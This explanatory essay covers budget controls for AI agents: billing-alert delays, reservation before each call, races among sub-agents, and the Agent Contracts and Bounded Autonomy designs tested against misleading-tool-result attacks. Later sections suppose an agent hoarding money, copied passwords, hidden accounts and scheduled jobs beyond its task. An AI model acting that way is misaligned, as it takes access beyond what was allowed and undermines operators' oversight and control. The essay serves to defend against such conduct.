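An alert reports spending but doesn't block it. AWS updates the billing data behind its budget alerts at least once a day, and AWS warns customers that their costs may pass the threshold before the alert arrives. Suppose an agent spends *r* dollars an hour, the data arrive *L* hours late, and someone takes *D* hours to respond. An alert set at *A* dollars then lets the bill reach about

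*A* + *r* · (*L* + *D*)

At the DN42 agent's average rate of $272 an hour, a 24-hour lag adds more than $6,500 to whatever threshold the operator chose.

Automating the response removes only *D*. AWS offers budget actions, which can restrict an account or stop machines when spending passes a threshold. Khan counts them among the controls that a customer's program can't bypass. But InfoQ points out that they rely on the same delayed data and so take effect after the money is spent. They work more like an alert with an automatic response than a hard cap.

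AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection uses machine learning to find unusual spending. According to AWS documentation, it runs about three times a day on data that can be 24 hours old, and it needs ten days of history before it can check a service that is new to the customer. An agent that starts using an expensive service for the first time could therefore do all its damage before the tool can detect anything.

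According to the same documentation, the tool did not monitor products sold through AWS's marketplace, including Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock. The three-person agency's $14,000 bill was for Claude on Bedrock, so the tool probably missed it. Thieves had caused that bill, but the tool would also have missed a runaway agent's spending on Claude. InfoQ passed on advice to run anomaly detection on Bedrock spending alone, which would not have helped with Claude until AWS (2026) extended the tool to these models on August 19. AWS announced no change to the tool's speed.

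Waste is also hard to notice in a large account. FinOps Foundation's *Anomaly Detection at Multi-Million Dollar Cloud Spend Scale* describes a team at a pharmaceutical company that rented three very large machines for about $98,000 a month. The company's monthly cloud bill was over $3.5 million, so the machines increased it by less than 3 percent. In an account of that size, the DN42 agent's $6,531 would have added less than 6 percent to one day's spending.

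Even an early alarm does little good if nobody acts on it. *AWS's own alarms saw the problem coming, and still didn't stop it* (Heaton, 2026) describes a fault on July 16 that made AWS display estimated charges in the trillions and quadrillions of dollars. AWS's alarms detected the fault within eight minutes, but they neither stopped the calculation nor alerted the engineers. AWS began investigating about four and a half hours later, after customers complained.

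The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* reports that Amazon took five months to notice that a job matching authors to products had gone 860 percent over budget. These figures suggest a budget of about $190,000. If spending was steady, it passed that amount in a little over two weeks, so a one-day delay in billing data can't explain why Amazon took another four and a half months to notice.

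InfoQ recommends alerts on actions as well as on spending. AWS's activity log records an order for a machine within minutes, but the cost can take up to a day to appear. With an alert on orders for large machines, the DN42 operator could have learned of the first five before the agent made any copies. An operator can also block an agent's account from renting expensive types of machine. Neither measure requires the operator to know what the agent has spent.

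### The wallet that refilled itself

A prepaid balance works as a hard cap if the service stops when the money runs out. Branden Jenkins, the Maxio chief executive whose agent wasted $1,000 over a weekend, had turned off that protection. As Lichtenberg reports, Jenkins had set the wallet to add another $1,000 from a credit card each time it ran dry. The most such a wallet can lose after *k* refills is

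$1,000 · (*k* + 1)

and nothing limited *k*. At the DN42 agent's average rate, the wallet would have refilled more than six times a day.

Many of Jenkins's employees had limits and needed approval to spend more, but Jenkins did not. With an approval step, a person can add money to a useful run, and a run that nobody is watching stops at its limit. Jenkins could also have limited the number of refills to two a month, for example, which would have set a hard cap of $3,000.

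### Reserving money before each call

To keep an agent from overspending, a program has to reserve money before each call. Let *C* be the cap, *S* the amount already spent, and *P* the amount reserved for calls in progress.

1. Estimate the most the next call could cost, *e*.
2. If *S* + *P* + *e* is greater than *C*, refuse the call.
3. Otherwise add *e* to *P* and send the call.
4. When the result arrives, subtract *e* from *P* and add the actual cost to *S*.

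If no call costs more than its estimate, *S* + *P* can't exceed *C*, because step 3 happens only when the new total fits within *C* and step 4 never raises the total.

A lost connection complicates step 4, because the provider may have charged for a call whose result never arrived. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases the reservation only if it can confirm that the call never started. When it has no better measurement, it charges the full reserved amount.

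### When sub-agents share a budget

The check in step 2 and the reservation in step 3 must happen as a single operation. Otherwise several sub-agents can each check the budget before any of them has reserved anything. Suppose $10 remains and four sub-agents look at the same moment. Each finds $10 available and spends it, so together they spend $40. In general, if *n* sub-agents each read a remaining budget of *B* and then work without checking again, they can spend up to

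*n* · *B*

Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which program acts first.

Checking before every call reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. Suppose each call costs *c*. When the last call starts, recorded spending is at most *B* − *c*, and each of the *n* sub-agents may have one call in progress. The total can therefore reach

(*B* − *c*) + *n* · *c* = *B* + (*n* − 1) · *c*

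A tree of 156 agents making 50-cent calls could go up to $77.50 over budget. If each agent had checked only once, together they could have spent 156 times the budget.

Khan tested the race with three sub-agents that each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. In most versions, the program estimated that a call would cost 31 units, each a thousandth of a cent, and the actual cost was 23. One disciplined version used a Python counter with a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check and update the budget. Another divided the budget among the sub-agents in advance, and a third used a lock in the programming language Rust.

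| Version | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Total spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, with lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, divided budget | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, divided budget | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, with lock (shorter prompt) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

Khan used the model's least random setting, so the 30 runs of each version were nearly identical. They are better read as one clear demonstration of the race than as 30 separate pieces of evidence.

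The versions with stricter budget controls also did less work. Two calls would have used 46 units, within the budget of 60, but their estimates totaled 62, so the lock allowed only one. Dividing the budget gave each sub-agent 20 units, less than the estimate for a call, so none of them ran.

Khan's own contribution is the divided version in Rust. The Rust compiler rejects a program that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it over, so a developer can't create this race by forgetting a lock. For a single agent, Khan found that a four-line Python counter enforced the budget just as well.

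### What reservation costs

An estimate of a call's cost has to allow for the longest permitted answer and for a cache that may not work. Suppose an agent sends 100,000 tokens at $5 per million and may write up to 8,000 at $25 per million. The program reserves 70 cents. If nine-tenths of the input comes from the cache at a tenth of the price, and the answer is 1,000 tokens long, the call costs 12 cents, about a sixth of the amount reserved.

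Khan's default method typically reserved four to six times the actual cost. The unused part returns to the budget after each call, so reserving too much mainly blocks other calls in the meantime and stops the agent early. In a live test with 40 tasks and a five-cent cap, the program completed 22 tasks, spending 4.04 cents, and refused the other 18. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost so far, but it was too little to cover a single reservation.

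A method that adjusts to past calls lowered the typical reservation to about twice the true cost. Counting each prompt's tokens exactly brought the reservation close to the true cost, but added roughly one to two seconds per call. That delay matters for an agent that makes hundreds of quick calls, but less for one that waits minutes for each answer.

Hidden reasoning tokens leave a more serious gap. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it even when the customer can't see it. Khan puts this hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. The usual limit on output doesn't apply to it for the reasoning models. In the 70-cent example, 40,000 reasoning tokens would add a dollar that the program had not reserved. The remedy is to set the provider's limit on reasoning, where there is one, and include that amount in the estimate.

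Reservation also depends on the provider reporting costs correctly. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of what it charged, and two-thirds of sessions went over budget without the program detecting it. When the provider reported only a fifth of its charges, checking the true bill after every three calls cut the average overspend from 138 percent of the budget to 23 percent. But this requires up-to-date billing data, and AWS billing data can be a day old.

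### Budgets for a whole task

Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts apply the idea to entire tasks. A contract specifies the agent's inputs, the required output, the tools it may use, its resource and time limits, what counts as success, and when the work must end. An agent that delegates to sub-agents must divide its budget among them, so their budgets can't add up to more than the parent's. The design holds back about 10 to 15 percent as a reserve and puts any budget a finished agent hasn't used into a shared pool.

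In 50 research tasks with three agents each, the sub-budgets never exceeded the parent's budget. One agent still used 56,000 tokens on an allowance of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. Ye and Tan explain that a monitor that gets the token count only after a call returns can't prevent a single oversized call. Limiting output length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

A second experiment gave pairs of agents 70 programming problems. Pairs under contract had 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and regularly saw how much they had used. Pairs without a contract had six rounds and no token limit. The contracts cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The token limit can't have had much effect, since average use was so far below it. The round limit and the information about usage probably caused most of the reduction, but the experiment changed them together, so their separate effects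 are unclear.

Chen and colleagues designed Bounded Autonomy to withstand attackers who feed an agent misleading or oversized tool results. Its controls sit in a trusted program, the host, which the agent can't alter:

1. The host divides the task into fixed subtasks, each with its permitted tools and a hidden test of completion. The agent may change its plan within a subtask but can't create new ones.
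2. When a subtask becomes available, the host gives it one token budget, based on earlier runs without attacks. Retrying or restarting the subtask brings no new budget.
3. Every model and tool call passes through a gateway, which reserves the tokens, sends the call, records the actual use and checks the result before releasing it.
4. If a subtask runs out of tokens or appears to be stuck, the host freezes it. Any further attempt has to draw on a recovery pool that the host set aside at the start and that nothing can refill.

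At every moment the accounts satisfy

*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃

where *H* is the cap on the whole task, *S* the tokens used and *P* those reserved. *A*₁ is what the subtasks still hold, *A*₂ what the host has not yet allocated and *A*₃ what remains in the recovery pool. Retrying moves tokens between these accounts but can't add any. This closes the loophole in limits that apply only to each attempt.

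Chen and colleagues compared the design with an agent that had the same subtasks but none of the controls. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash and no attack, both completed 76 percent of tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. The table shows the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without controls | Tokens with controls | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
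| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Repeated timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The controls were most effective against oversized results. They saved only 5 percent when tools returned errors, the attack most like an accidental retry loop. But that attack consisted of at most four false timeouts per task, so even the agent without controls didn't reach runaway consumption. A tool that failed every time would better test whether the design prevents large losses.

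The guarantee also depends on Chen and colleagues' assumptions that the provider enforces its output limit and reports usage accurately, and that no call can bypass the gateway. Hidden reasoning could break the first assumption, and a stray API key could let calls bypass the gateway.

### What a hard stop costs

A cap can stop an agent halfway through its work. Chen and colleagues measured this effect by removing the recovery pool. Under the three attacks, agents completed 21 to 31 percent of tasks without the pool and 55 to 64 percent with it. When the pool was available, they used less than 40 percent of it on average. A modest reserve that lets an agent finish or save its work can therefore greatly increase the number of tasks completed.

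A strict limit may also prevent work that someone would gladly have paid for. Ye and Tan's agents solved 37 of the 70 programming problems with a contract and 42 without one. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. If it was real, each extra solution took about 436,000 tokens. At $5 per million tokens, that is a little over $2, which many programmers would consider a bargain.

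According to nocode.tech, AWS has long argued against hard spending caps on the ground that stopping a business's systems in the middle of a transaction does more harm than a large charge. Automatic limits can also respond to wrong billing data. During the false estimates of July 2026, one customer with an $18 threshold received warnings of a $78 million bill. If that customer had set up automatic budget actions, AWS might have shut down healthy machines because of a display error.

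These are good reasons not to put a hard cap on an account that runs a shop's checkout, but weaker reasons to leave an experimental agent without one. InfoQ recommends giving each agent workload its own cloud account, which lets the operator cut off the agent without affecting anything else. Refusing its new orders and pausing its machines is easier to undo than deleting the machines, although a paused machine may still incur storage charges.

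### Hoarding under every cap

An enforced spending cap limits overconsumption whether the cause is a retry loop, an oversized machine or too many sub-agents, but an agent can hoard resources without reaching its cap.

Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks with a cap of $10 each, and moves 50 cents from each budget into its own account. It ends up with $500, and no task exceeds its cap. Lowering the cap to $5 might halve the hoard, but it would also halve the budget for legitimate work.

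An agent can hoard things without adding to any spending total, for example by copying a password, opening a free account or scheduling a program to run next month. *Agent libOS* distinguishes a budget, which limits how much permitted work can run, from permission to do that work. An operator worried about hoarding should require separate permission to create accounts and credentials, however little they cost.

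Expiring access limits a hoard directly. If an agent sets aside *d* dollars of credit a day and each credit expires after *T* days, it can never hold more than about

*d* · *T*

An agent that saves $10 of credits a day can hoard at most $70 if the credits expire after a week, but $3,650 in a year if they never expire. InfoQ recommends short-lived credentials mainly to protect against theft, but they also limit hoarding, because a copied credential stops working soon after the task. Expiry doesn't help with money the agent has moved to an outside account, or with a long-lived password it found during the task.

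The operator therefore also needs an inventory of what exists when the task ends. It should come from the provider's records, because an agent's own log may be incomplete, as the Codex session's was. The operator can label every machine, account, key and scheduled job with the task that needs it and an end date. Anything unlabeled or past its date needs an explanation. Separate accounts make the search easier, but an account that the agent opened elsewhere under another name would not appear in the inventory. Finding that account would require records of the agent's network traffic and payments.

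It is safer for the operator to cancel the agent's credentials first, then stop its programs and scheduled jobs, and then remove its machines. If the operator deletes a machine while the credentials still work, the agent or one of its scripts can rent another. The operator should also replace any password or key the agent could have read, because no inventory can show whether the agent copied it. Some leftovers will be useful results, so it makes sense to disconnect and review the leftovers before deleting anything.

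Khan, Ye and Tan, and Chen and colleagues tested their designs on waste. Their experiments did not include an agent that tried to keep resources, so the case for these hoarding remedies rests on reasoning and ordinary security practice.

### Where the remedies help or hinder each other

| Measure | Effect on overconsumption | Effect on hoarding |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Contains the loss on every account it covers | Limits how fast the agent can take money, not how long it keeps it |
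| Alert on new machines and keys | Reveals a runaway order within minutes | Reveals new resources as the agent acquires them |
| Separate account for each agent | Allows a hard stop without harming other services | Makes the inventory shorter and easier to check |
| Expiring credentials | Prevent new orders, though rented machines keep charging | Make saved access worthless |
| Removal of leftovers | Ends charges for forgotten machines | Takes back what the agent kept |
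| Unspent budget carried forward | Gives the agent a reason to economise | Lets it build up a reserve |
| Unspent budget that expires | May encourage spending before the deadline | Prevents a reserve |

An operator who wants to discourage waste might let an agent carry its unspent budget into the next task. If the agent values having a budget, this gives it a reason to stop when another attempt isn't worth the cost, but it could also lead the agent to skimp on the current task. The agent could also save enough to make one very expensive mistake. If it receives $10 per task and spends $4 on average, it will have saved $600 after a hundred tasks and could spend $610 on the next one instead of $10.

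Both of the new designs avoid this by returning unspent tokens to a common pool that the agent doesn't own. Because the agent gains nothing by saving tokens, it has one less reason to hoard them, but it also gets no reward for thrift. The operator can still measure thrift and prefer agents or settings that use fewer tokens.

The way an agent gets its budget can create a similar problem. Ye and Tan let agents negotiate by requesting an amount, with a cap to prevent excessive requests. An agent that might run out has a reason to request more than it expects to use, and other agents can't use the excess until it finishes. Basing budgets on what similar tasks have used, as Chen and colleagues do, gives the agent less influence over the amount. But if earlier agents were wasteful, the new budgets will allow the same waste, so the operator has to remove runaway runs from the history first.
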